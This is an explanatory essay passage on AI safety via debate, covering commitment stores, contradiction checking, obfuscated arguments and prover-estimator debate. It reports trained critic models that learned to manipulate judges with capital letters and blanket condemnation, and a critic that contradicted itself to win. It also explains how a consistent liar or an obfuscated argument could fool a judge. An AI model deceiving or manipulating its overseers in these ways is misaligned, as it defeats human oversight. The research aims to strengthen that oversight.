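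Some of the slips had little to do with memory. In a follow-up test with the six other models, where conversations ran to 50 turns, the models could recite every rule about numbers but followed only 19 out of 24. All five failures involved counting something in the reply, which models do badly even when they can state the rule correctly.

A smaller check in the same paper, covering ten replies from each model, makes the main result less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rule in six replies but stated it correctly only once when asked, and in at least one case it refused to state it. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which never failed the main test, obeyed the rule every time here but answered the user's question properly in only five replies. The percentages evidently depend heavily on the tasks, and a model can misstate its own commitments even when it keeps them.

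A user's rule also differs from a debater's claim. Of the five kinds of rule, remembering a stated fact was most like a debater's claim, and models handled that kind best. But the main test used one rule at a time, while a debater may have dozens of commitments. When Zhu and Yuan set two rules together, models obeyed both in 76.5% of 34 replies.

### Reminders, and reminders that are out of date

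If models break rules they can recite, repeating the rule may help. Zhu and Yuan tried this with software that adds the current rule to the conversation before every reply, rewrites the rule as a condition that a program can check, and asks for a new reply, up to twice, if a reply doesn't meet the condition.

| Model, after 12 turns | Without reminders | With the full method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 99.2% |
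| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 78.4% |

Restating the rule produced 62% of the improvement on average and made the exchanges only about 13% longer. A debate could similarly show each debater its own commitment store before it speaks. This should reduce accidental contradictions, but it would also help a dishonest debater stay consistent.

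The reminders have to be accurate. In another test, the user cancelled or changed the rule partway through. Models that saw only the conversation wrongly followed the old rule in 1 of 35 replies. When the software kept reminding them of the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35, and when it reminded them of the new rule, they never followed the old one. Similarly, if Alice withdraws her claim that no doctor knew who was taking the drug, but the store still lists it, she may go back to defending it and contradict herself because of the outdated record.

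### Does length do the damage?

If length itself made models unreliable, the simplest fix would be to keep debates short. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) tested whether it does in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, using 999 yes-or-no questions and three small open models. They asked each question either alone or at the end of a conversation of up to 21 turns, and the models could answer "I don't know". The earlier turns were procedural small talk, discussion of related topics, discussion of made-up names, or hints toward the wrong answer.

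Longer conversations mostly made no difference or improved the answers. One model answered only 14% of the questions correctly when they were asked on their own, but did much better after small talk. The worrying exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which gave fewer correct answers and said "I don't know" less often as the misleading conversations grew longer.

A debate contains misleading material by design, since one side may be arguing for a false answer in every turn. The exception therefore matters more for debate than the rule, though it comes from one small model, and stronger models may be harder to mislead. Zhu and Yuan also found some decline over more turns even without misleading hints. In a test with 40 rules, GPT-5.4 fell from 96.0% after 12 turns to 82.5% after 50, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 100% to 95.0%. On this evidence, models seem fairly reliable in a debate of ten or twelve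 turns but would need reminders in one of fifty.

### The same question in different surroundings

Copies of an honest debater may also disagree because they have read different things before the question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured how much irrelevant text changes a model's answers. They asked each question 30 times as written and 30 times with a harmless sentence in front of it. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

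They scored each question by how similar the two sets of answers were:

consistency = 1 − D(answers to the original question, answers with added sentences)

D measures the distance between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. If consistency is a sign of knowledge, correct answers should score higher than incorrect ones. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher in a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, averaged over 16 models. Guessing would give 50%.

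| Questions | Agreement when repeating the same question | Consistency with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 86% | 92% |
| Short factual questions | 79% | 82% |
| Common sense | 64% | 72% |
| High-school statistics | 58% | 60% |

Adding irrelevant sentences worked better on all four sets than repeating the question. This could help Bob cross-examine Alice. If every copy of Alice reads the same text, the copies may repeat the same unfounded answer, so Bob could put a different irrelevant sentence before each copy's question and see whether the answers hold.

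Consistency was hardly better than guessing at picking out correct answers to the statistics questions, because models gave stable but wrong answers to many of them, apparently due to a shared misconception. These were also single questions with no opponent and nobody lying. The added sentences were neutral, whereas Bob has a strong incentive to choose a sentence that would unsettle an honest answer.

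### How many mismatches should count?

These slips matter because a dishonest debater can collect them to use against an honest opponent. At the 2% slip rate from the earlier example, an honest debater who answers ten questions has an 18% chance of at least one mismatch, so a judge who treats any mismatch as proof of lying would wrongly judge many honest debaters to be lying.

Suppose Bob asks ten copies of Alice the same question, which has two possible answers. The judge could require a minimum number of copies to depart from the majority answer before taking notice. The table shows how often that happens for an honest debater who makes a mistake 2% of the time and for three liars who have settled on their story to different degrees.

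| Dissenting answers required | Honest debater | Liar, 50–50 | Liar, 70–30 | Liar, 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 99.8% | 97% | 65% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 98% | 85% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 89% | 62% | 7% |

Requiring three dissenting answers almost eliminates false alarms and still catches 89% of liars who answer at random. It also makes an alarm much stronger evidence of lying. An alarm is then about a thousand times as likely from a random liar as from an honest debater, compared with about five times as likely when one dissenting answer is enough to raise it.

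Bob will probably ask more than one question. If he puts each of 50 questions to ten copies of Alice, at least one answer will almost certainly dissent even if Alice is honest. Requiring three dissenting answers to the same question keeps the chance of a false alarm across all 50 questions to about 4%.

These figures assume that slips are independent and spread evenly across questions. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest otherwise, because models are much less stable on some questions than on others. Suppose Alice answers at random on one question in 25, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous, and never slips on the rest. She still slips in 2% of her answers overall, but requiring three dissenting answers gives a false alarm rate of 3.6% per question instead of 0.1%, because her slips are clustered. Bob could raise that rate much further by deliberately choosing ambiguous questions.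 Before choosing a threshold, a designer would have to measure how an honest model's slips are distributed across questions, not just their average rate.

The threshold does little against a liar whose copies agree 90% of the time. Bob still has to catch her by comparing the copies with Alice herself.

The same comparison can wrongly flag an honest debater whose one mistake comes in the main debate. Nearly all her copies will give the correct answer, so she will look exactly like a liar who has changed her story. No threshold can prevent this, so she needs a chance to correct the statement.

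### A program that keeps the store

The formal dialogue systems of the 1970s and later assumed that speakers would label their own moves. Language models make it possible to let people and models argue in ordinary sentences and have software fill in the commitment stores. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built such a program, called PERSUASIO, on Prakken's rules. After each turn of up to five sentences, it works like this:

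1. A language model reads each sentence, along with the two previous turns, and labels it as one of Prakken's six moves.
2. If the sentence makes a claim or gives a reason, the model checks whether the speaker's store already contains something similar. If not, the statement goes in.
3. If the sentence concedes something, the model checks whether it accepts a statement in the opponent's store. If it accepts the opponent's opening claim, the debate ends and the opponent wins.
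4. If the sentence retracts something, the model finds the matching entries and deletes them. A debater who retracts its own opening claim loses.

A debate without a winner is a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part.

None of these steps checks whether a new statement conflicts with the speaker's earlier ones. The program would add both of Alice's statements about the doctors to her store and continue the debate without detecting the contradiction.

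Step 2 could even discard the evidence of a contradiction. The model has to check whether a new statement is "already in or semantically similar to" the store. "No doctor knew who was taking the drug" and "one doctor knew who was taking the drug" share nearly all their words. If the model classified them as similar, it would drop the second as a duplicate, and Alice's store would look consistent.

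The labels are also unreliable. Robinson and colleagues tested three models on 60 sentences, about ten for each kind of move, and each model labelled roughly two thirds of them correctly. Many of the errors confused "why" with "question", which matters little because neither move changes a store. But the models also mislabelled moves that determine what enters a store, what leaves it and who loses. When the researchers left out "why" and "question", the average F1 score, which combines missed labels with false ones and is 1 for perfect labelling, rose only from about 0.6 to about 0.75.

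### Persuasive to readers, less successful under the rules

Robinson and colleagues used the program for 192 debates about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 participants were 13 computer science students and nine language model set-ups. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each used in three ways: alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database. Of the debates, 144 were between models, 36 were between a person and a model, and 12 were between people.

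They then ranked the participants twice. The formal ranking used the wins, losses and draws that the program recorded. For the other, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, giving 9,702 judgments. Both rankings used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every participant a strength and assumes that a participant of strength s beats one of strength t with probability

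e^s / (e^s + e^t)

The nine model set-ups took the top nine places in the ranking for persuasiveness. In the ranking under the formal rules, a person came first, and GPT-4o with agents and a database, which readers had found most persuasive, came thirteenth. Robinson and colleagues write that people took six of the top ten places in the formal ranking, but their table lists five. They conclude that models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically.

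The models still placed higher than people on average in the formal ranking, but by a smaller margin than in the ranking by readers. The average place was 8 for the models and about 14 for people, compared with 5 and 16 in the readers' ranking. All nine model set-ups finished in the top fourteen, and people took all of the bottom eight places.

The formal ranking is also a doubtful measure of logic. A debater lost only by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own, and each model judged for itself whether it had done so. In debates with a person, GPT-4o interpreted the person's sentences. A debater that never gave in could contradict itself in every turn and still get at least a draw. Robinson and colleagues chose this arrangement because they thought it resembled the way people argue. They acknowledge that some models may be more likely to concede than others and that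 a neutral referee might produce different results.

This scoring creates the wrong incentives for AI debate, because a debater loses if it admits a mistake but not if it stands by it.

The readers' ranking has a different weakness. Each excerpt contained four consecutive turns from a debate that could last 40, so readers saw only two turns by the speaker they were rating. They couldn't have known if that speaker had said the opposite fifteen turns earlier. Readers also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (0.188, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although different groups of readers produced similar overall rankings.

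Finally, each person took part in only a few debates, Mistral Medium on its own never faced a person, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. The study shows that a program can run a formal debate in ordinary language, but because nobody counted the contradictions, we can't tell from it whether models contradict themselves more than people do.

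### Arguing well without following the argument

A language model that debates fluently may still be unable to keep track of what was said. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) found that models could sustain a debate over many turns without showing that they understood how its parts fitted together. According to Robinson and colleagues, De Wynter and Yuan had people and language models debate under a formal dialogue model, then compared how well the language models kept a debate going with how well they understood its structure and context.

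Both skills matter to a record-keeper, but the second matters more. A model needs only a plausible next sentence to continue the drug debate, whereas keeping the store requires it to recognise that "fair enough, but they still got better" concedes one point and defends another. The labelling errors in PERSUASIO involve this kind of judgement.

### Looking for the conflict

Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, measured how well models notice contradictions in very long conversations. They generated 100 conversations between a user and an assistant, the shortest about 100,000 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), and planted contradictory statements far apart. They asked questions testing ten memory skills and gave partial credit for incomplete answers.

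Of the ten skills, the models were worst at dealing with contradictions. None of the four scored above 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best score for finding a stated fact was 0.608. Searching the conversation for relevant passages didn't help, and neither did a notebook in which a model recorded important facts after every turn.

Keeping track of what was said in a debate is probably easier today than these results suggest, because the models tested were older and mostly small, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the conversations were far longer than a typical debate. Still, the notebook resembles a commitment store, and its failure suggests that a store needs a separate step to check for conflicts.

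One such step is to compare every statement with every earlier one. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score that does this for a speaker with T lines:

consistency = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ)

The sum covers every line rₜ after the first. A model compares two lines and outputs J, which is 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they conflict. The minimum is over all earlier lines rᵢ, so rₜ scores 0 if it conflicts with any of them.

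The number of comparisons and the number of errors both grow quickly as a debater makes more statements. If Alice makes 50 statements, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If only one pair is contradictory and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, the judge would receive about twelve false alarms and one real contradiction. An honest debater who made 50 statements would also get about twelve false alarms, so a judge who only counted alarms would learn almost nothing. Under the formula, a perfectly consistent speaker would score about 0.79 instead of 1.

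The actual error rate may be higher than 1%. In the experiments by Zhu and Yuan, the model that checked replies had the easier task of comparing one reply with one known rule, yet it disagreed with the majority of human raters on 6.7% of 120 replies, usually by being too strict.

Comparing pairs also misses some contradictions. "The trial was blind", "if the trial was blind, the doctors' hopes didn't affect the result" and "the doctors' hopes did affect the result" can't all be true, but any two of them can be true together. Checking every group of three among 50 statements would take another 19,600 comparisons.

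Abdulhai and colleagues also used consistency scores as rewards to train models that play a patient, a student or a conversation partner. They report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, measured by how well each line fitted the assigned character. The characters are invented, so the training improved the same skill that a liar needs. A detector that catches today's untrained liars may catch far fewer once debaters have trained against it.

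### Translating speech into logic

R-Debater, a system that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed to win debates, looks for flaws in a different way. It uses a language model to analyse everything the opponent has said, in three steps. The first turns the main claims into short formulas, such as Cause(A, B) or Negate(P). The second connects the formulas into a chain of reasoning in ordinary language. The third searches the chain for contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning and overgeneralisation. R-Debater then uses the flaws it finds to write its reply.

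In one example, the opponent argued that young employees who question workplace rules "will only cause internal disorder". R-Debater replied that this treats all questioning as destructive, and that companies often benefit from employees' criticism.

When Li and colleagues removed these steps, the score for logic in R-Debater's own speeches fell from 0.954 to 0.875. This suggests that analysing the opponent's case helps a debater argue. But a judge would need to know how many of the reported flaws were real and how many real flaws the system missed, and the score doesn't measure either.

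Each step can lose information. The third step reads only the chain of reasoning, so it can't recover a detail that the first step dropped. Suppose the first step turns Alice's explanation of the dose change into Cause(headaches, lower dose). This summarizes her point fairly but leaves out that the doctors saw which patients were taking the drug, and without that detail there is no contradiction to find. The translation can also leave ambiguity in place. Like an entry in a commitment store, Increase(displacement of iceberg) doesn't show which meaning Alice intends. No theorem prover checks the formulas, so the last step still depends on a language model's opinion.

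Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, avoid translation by having each debater write its own structured record. It lists definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, shows which depend on which, and gives each a strength from 0 to 1. Debaters can change the record only through explicit edits, so every withdrawal leaves a trace. No entry may be stronger than the weakest entry it depends on:

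strength(v) ≤ min strength(u), over every active u that v depends on

If Alice lowers the strength of *blind* to 0.2, any claim that depends on it automatically falls to 0.2 or less. This settles much of what should happen when a premise fails.

However, the rule as defined in the paper has a gap. A withdrawn entry gets a strength of 0, but the software also leaves it out of later calculations. If Alice's claim depends on both *better* and *blind*, and she withdraws *blind*, only *better* still limits the claim. Withdrawing the premise would therefore leave her claim stronger than admitting that the premise is doubtful. Under Krabbe's rule, withdrawing it would make the whole linked argument fail.

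The debaters in this system are supposed to improve their own beliefs, which gives them a reason to keep honest records that a debater trained to win doesn't have. Alice could leave out that her claim depends on *blind*, and the software would have nothing to pass on.

### What the judge has to take on trust

Suppose the software reports that Alice has contradicted herself about the doctors. If the judge accepts this without checking, it is trusting that the software recorded both statements correctly, that she hadn't withdrawn one, that they conflict, and that the conflict matters to the question. If the software got each of these right 90% of the time, independently, only about 66% of its reports would be right on all four.

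Quotations remove some of this uncertainty. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, trained a small model to copy relevant earlier turns word for word before answering a question, which improved its answers modestly. If a contradiction checker had to quote Alice's conflicting statements in the same way, an ordinary text search could confirm that she made both. The judge would then read the two statements and decide whether they conflict. Alice could add anything the quotations left out, such as a later correction.

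Letting the judge check each report makes false alarms less harmful, but it doesn't help with contradictions that the software misses. The judge may take an empty list of reports as a sign that Alice has been consistent. This false assurance is more dangerous than having no software, because a judge without it would know that nobody had looked for contradictions. The software may also miss the same contradictions as the debaters if all three are versions of the same model. Before relying on an empty list, a designer would have to test the software on planted contradictions in debates of the same length.

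## What can a consistent liar still get away with?

Software that caught every contradiction would still miss some lies, because false statements can be consistent with each other. Suppose Alice invents the whole drug trial. She says that 400 patients took part, that no doctor knew who was taking the drug, and that the patients who took it improved more than the others. These statements don't contradict each other, even though the trial never happened. If Bob argues just as consistently that the drug doesn't work, at least one of them is wrong, but checking each side for contradictions can't show which.

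Memory-erased copies don't help much against a liar who plans her story in advance, because every copy can repeat it. To expose her, Bob needs a fact from outside the story, and the judge has to see why it matters.

### Leaving out the exception

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) studies debates in which players may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) turns these games into logic programs, which makes it possible to define different degrees of dishonesty. Each player starts with its own facts and rules and adds what the opponent says. The players take turns defeating each other's latest argument, and a player who has no reply loses. Some rules have exceptions, and a player may argue as if an exception doesn't apply until somebody shows that it does.

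In Sakama's example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue about a suspect:

1. The prosecutor says that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive.
2. The defence replies that he isn't guilty, since there is no evidence.
3. The prosecutor says that a witness saw him on the night of the crime.
4. The defence replies that the witness isn't credible, because it was dark.
5. The prosecutor says that it wasn't dark, because the victim's apartment had a light.

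The prosecutor knows that the light was broken. An honest prosecutor would have no reply to the fourth move and would lose, but the dishonest one can keep arguing. A commitment store would show no contradiction, because the prosecutor never mentions that the light was broken.

Sakama sorts claims by comparing them with what the player privately believes:

| Kind of claim | What the player believes |
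|---|---|
| Credible | The conclusion is true, for the reasons given |
| Misleading | The conclusion is true, but for other reasons |
| Incredible | The conclusion may or may not be true |
| Incorrect | The player doesn't accept the conclusion, but could without contradicting its own beliefs |
| False | The conclusion contradicts the player's beliefs |

Only credible claims count as honest. By these definitions, the prosecutor's claim about the light is incorrect but not false, because his beliefs, apart from what the defence said, don't settle whether it was dark. According to Sakama, a player who wants to win should use the least dishonest claim that works, and never needs a misleading one, because it could argue honestly for the same conclusion.

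Players in this model can't invent facts. They can deceive only by assuming something they have no right to assume, such as that the light was working. If none of their rules had exceptions, every claim they could make would be credible. Sakama also shows that an honest player wins if it knows everything its opponent knows and something more.

This is mildly encouraging for AI debate. When both debaters are copies of one model, the honest copy probably knows about the broken light too and can mention it. But Sakama's game has no judge. In a real debate, the prosecutor could insist that the light was working, and a judge who couldn't check would have to decide whom to believe.

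### Flaws that nobody can find

A lie can also survive when both debaters know it is false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a few mistakes that neither debater can locate. The dishonest debater commits to every step and answers questions about each one consistently. Cross-examination can't catch her changing her story to protect a false step, because she doesn't know which steps are false.

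Barnes and colleagues describe a physics debate in which Barnes argued both sides of whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther. When she argued the honest side, she couldn't say where that argument went wrong.

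Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making such arguments. Suppose both debaters know that a drug doesn't work, but neither knows whether it reduces inflammation. Alice makes two claims:

- The drug reduces inflammation.
- If the drug reduces inflammation, it works.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the drug does reduce inflammation, the "if" statement is false, and if it doesn't, the plain claim is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and Bob can't tell which. Alice then defends each claim with two more, using other facts that neither debater knows. Now one claim in four is false, and after another round, one in eight is. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

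Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, so it isn't clear how well hidden the mistakes were.

Judges can't distrust every long argument, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 statements before it was half complete. Where the two sides disagreed about a final statement, their confidence differed only slightly, at most about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident in a statement about an unfamiliar subject. A dishonest Bob can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake he can't find, which is exactly what an honest Bob says of an obfuscated one.

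Sometimes the honest side can explain why nobody has found the mistake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number of the kind used in encryption. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its prime factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. To say which claim is false, Bob would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and if he could do this for different values of X, he could find one. But he could tell the judge that testing whether a number has smaller factors is much easier than finding them, so his failure to find one proves little. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate.

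A reader suggested that the honest debater could always counter an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have turned out messy before. Such experience is hard to defend step by step to someone who doesn't share it.

### How eight errors disappear

When Alice claimed that there were 26 primes up to 100, Bob could check her count for each half of the range. Barnes and colleagues consider an example where he can't, because the debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and have to estimate larger ones.

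Suppose both debaters know that a long range contains exactly 50,000 primes, but Alice claims it contains 50,008. Bob asks how many are in each half.

1. Alice estimates 25,300 and 24,690. These add up to 49,990, which is 18 short of her claim.
2. She adds 9 to each, giving 25,309 and 24,699. The total is now 50,008.
3. Bob makes the same estimates. Both of her counts look 9 too high to him, so he has no reason to prefer either and picks one at random.
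4. Alice divides that half in the same way.

If the estimates are right on average, each half contains on average four of the eight extra primes. Bob's choice therefore discards about half of the errors he could have found. Suppose the full range consists of 1,024 ranges small enough to count:

| Choices Bob has made | Small ranges left | Average errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 1 | 512 | 4 |
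| 3 | 128 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 |

After ten choices, the debaters reach a range small enough for them to count the primes. If Alice's counts are off by one in eight of these small ranges and right in the rest, Bob wins 0.8% of the time. Poor estimates would give Bob more false counts to find, so the trick works best for a liar who estimates well.

Alice has committed to a definite number at every stage, and her numbers always add up. Bob could beat her by checking enough small ranges, but he would have to check about 320 of the 1,024 for a 95% chance of finding an error, so the debate would save little work.

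Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that only many mistakes could make its conclusion false. In their complexity analogy, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only the answers to problems in the class MA, which resembles NP except that the judge may toss coins while checking a proof. This falls far short of NEXP, the class that cross-examination seemed to offer.

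### Putting a probability on every claim

In the debates described so far, Alice wins if Bob can't find a mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reverses this, so Bob wins if neither debater can find one. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

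The order of the commitments matters:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false ones is.
4. The software works out what these probabilities imply about the original claim. Alice gains points if they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
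5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply 50%, she gains 0.2 points, multiplied by a weight that increases each round. Bob has to commit to all his probabilities before he knows which subclaim Alice will choose. Alice has to say whether his estimate is too high or too low before she sees his new estimates. In the last round, a copy of Alice with no memory of the debate supplies the piece of evidence that people judge, so the copy can't adapt it to what happened in earlier rounds.

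Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, but argues that her conclusion fails because one of them is certainly false. Whichever subclaim she chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides a flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She gains very little, even though Bob never finds the mistake.

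Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth. He needs more computing power than she does, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice breaks her claims into a few subclaims per round.

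### When a true argument loses

Bob's method also works against some true arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, and every step has to be right. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. His estimate for each step is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice has hardly anything to attack.

To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. However the errors are arranged, the conclusion must then satisfy

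P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In the earlier example, where two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, ρ is 4, because overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting papers. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. A chance of one in a thousand at each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, if the errors are arranged so that one step is always wrong.

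Only honest arguments need to be stable. Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. To defend a true answer, Alice needs just one stable argument, even if all the others are unstable, and she must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. The theorem's original version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the proof. A revision dated July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

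Buhl and colleagues point out that when an argument isn't stable, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one. This is a reasonable tradeoff for safety if it happens occasionally. But if most hard questions depend on long arguments in which every step has to be correct, the protocol will seldom be useful.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Even for a stable argument, the theory guarantees an honest prover a minimum reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) on a scale from −1 to 1, where d is the number of times a claim can be broken down. With ρ at 4 and d at 3, this is 1/256. A training method would need to detect that difference despite random variation between debates.

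*When Debate Fails* tested the protocol with language models. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. They debated whether a proposed answer to a question about a long passage was correct, and stronger models took the place of the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator after every batch of debates, using the *Brier score*

(y − p)²

where p is the estimated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. They updated the prover every fifth time, rewarding it for finding poor estimates and for reaching correct answers.

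The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, one subclaim was barely relevant to the claim it was supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

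These failures reinforced each other. When a subclaim was vague or irrelevant, the models standing in for the judge labeled it unreliably. The estimator then learned from those labels, and the prover couldn't discover which of its arguments exposed a bad estimate. The abstract mentions agents that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but the measurements mostly show a prover that learned almost nothing.

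The researchers call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, meaning that a reward can favour honesty in theory without giving a model enough information to learn to be honest. They don't regard their results as refuting the protocol, and suggest training the estimator on clear, checked subclaims before it plays against a prover. The debates were also too shallow for long obfuscated arguments, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

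### Swaying a judge without a contradiction

A debater may not need a hidden flaw if the judge responds to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read a debate between two language models about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The debaters had to use facts from the story. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

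- *anchoring*, which rearranges the argument so that early information dominates;
- *verbosity*, which makes it longer;
- *jargon*, which makes it sound technical or legal;
- *fallacies*, which add faulty reasoning such as a false choice between two options.

They applied each change sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the other side. Overall, the changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

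The evidence in each story stayed the same, but the longer arguments also contained an extra reason, which might fairly have persuaded some readers. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The average effect of jargon or long-windedness in ordinary debates is therefore probably smaller. But nobody had trained these debaters to manipulate judges, and a model rewarded for winning could find better techniques.

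Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the difference may only mean that two of the stories were easier.

Some judges seemed to resist manipulation. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. Neither comparison proves that warning judges or directing them to the evidence would help, since more careful readers may do better on all of these measures.

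### Critics that learn to shout

Debaters can also learn to manipulate the judge when researchers haven't asked them to. In Google DeepMind's study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Bob criticises Alice's solutions to mathematics problems. Debate made Alice more accurate, but according to the team's post about the study, Bob learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that her solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs, he manipulated the judge so successfully that Alice's accuracy collapsed, so the team had to limit the length of his visible criticism.

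The team accepts that Bob, the critic, may lie. After training, it keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's honesty matters only if it affects hers. Aiming only for Alice's honesty is more modest than aiming for an honest equilibrium. The team compares Bob to a defence lawyer who must argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. It also acknowledges that a length limit may keep Bob from explaining a subtle but real mistake.

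A smaller training experiment from July 2026 had a similar result. One model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, a copy of it criticised them, and a much weaker model judged. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more than when the judge read them without criticism. The judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. The experiment included only one run of each version, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

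In the version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say first that the solution looked correct and then, in the last turn of the debate, that the solution was wrong. The judge saw both statements and accepted the second. The critic could contradict itself because it had the last word and the judge didn't penalize the contradiction. It also had no reason to be honest about a good solution, since agreeing that the solution was correct meant losing.

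### When is a fixed target enough?

Defenders of debate can reply that a liar who stays consistent can't change her claims to escape an attack. In competitive debating, speakers lose points for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues want a different rule for AI debate, under which exposing a flaw in one argument is enough to win, even if the opponent has made several. Under that rule, Alice can't win by making more claims than Bob has room to answer. Once she has committed to the details, he can spend the whole debate on the weakest one.

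This defence works well when Bob knows where the flaw is and the judge can follow his explanation. In the iceberg example, holding Alice to one meaning leaves her with a plainly false premise. The defence also works when an argument is short enough for Bob to check every step. If a conclusion can be false only when many of its supporting claims are false, Bob can check claims at random. Ten checks have a 94% chance of finding a false claim if a quarter of the claims are false, but only a 1% chance if one in 1,024 is.

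Committing Alice to her claims about the invented drug trial helps only if it leads to something the judge can check. If she names the hospital where the trial took place, Bob can ask for its records. If she says only that the patients improved, she is committed to that claim, but Bob has no evidence to use against it. Similarly, Bob may know about the broken light, but he needs a repair bill or another witness to convince the judge.

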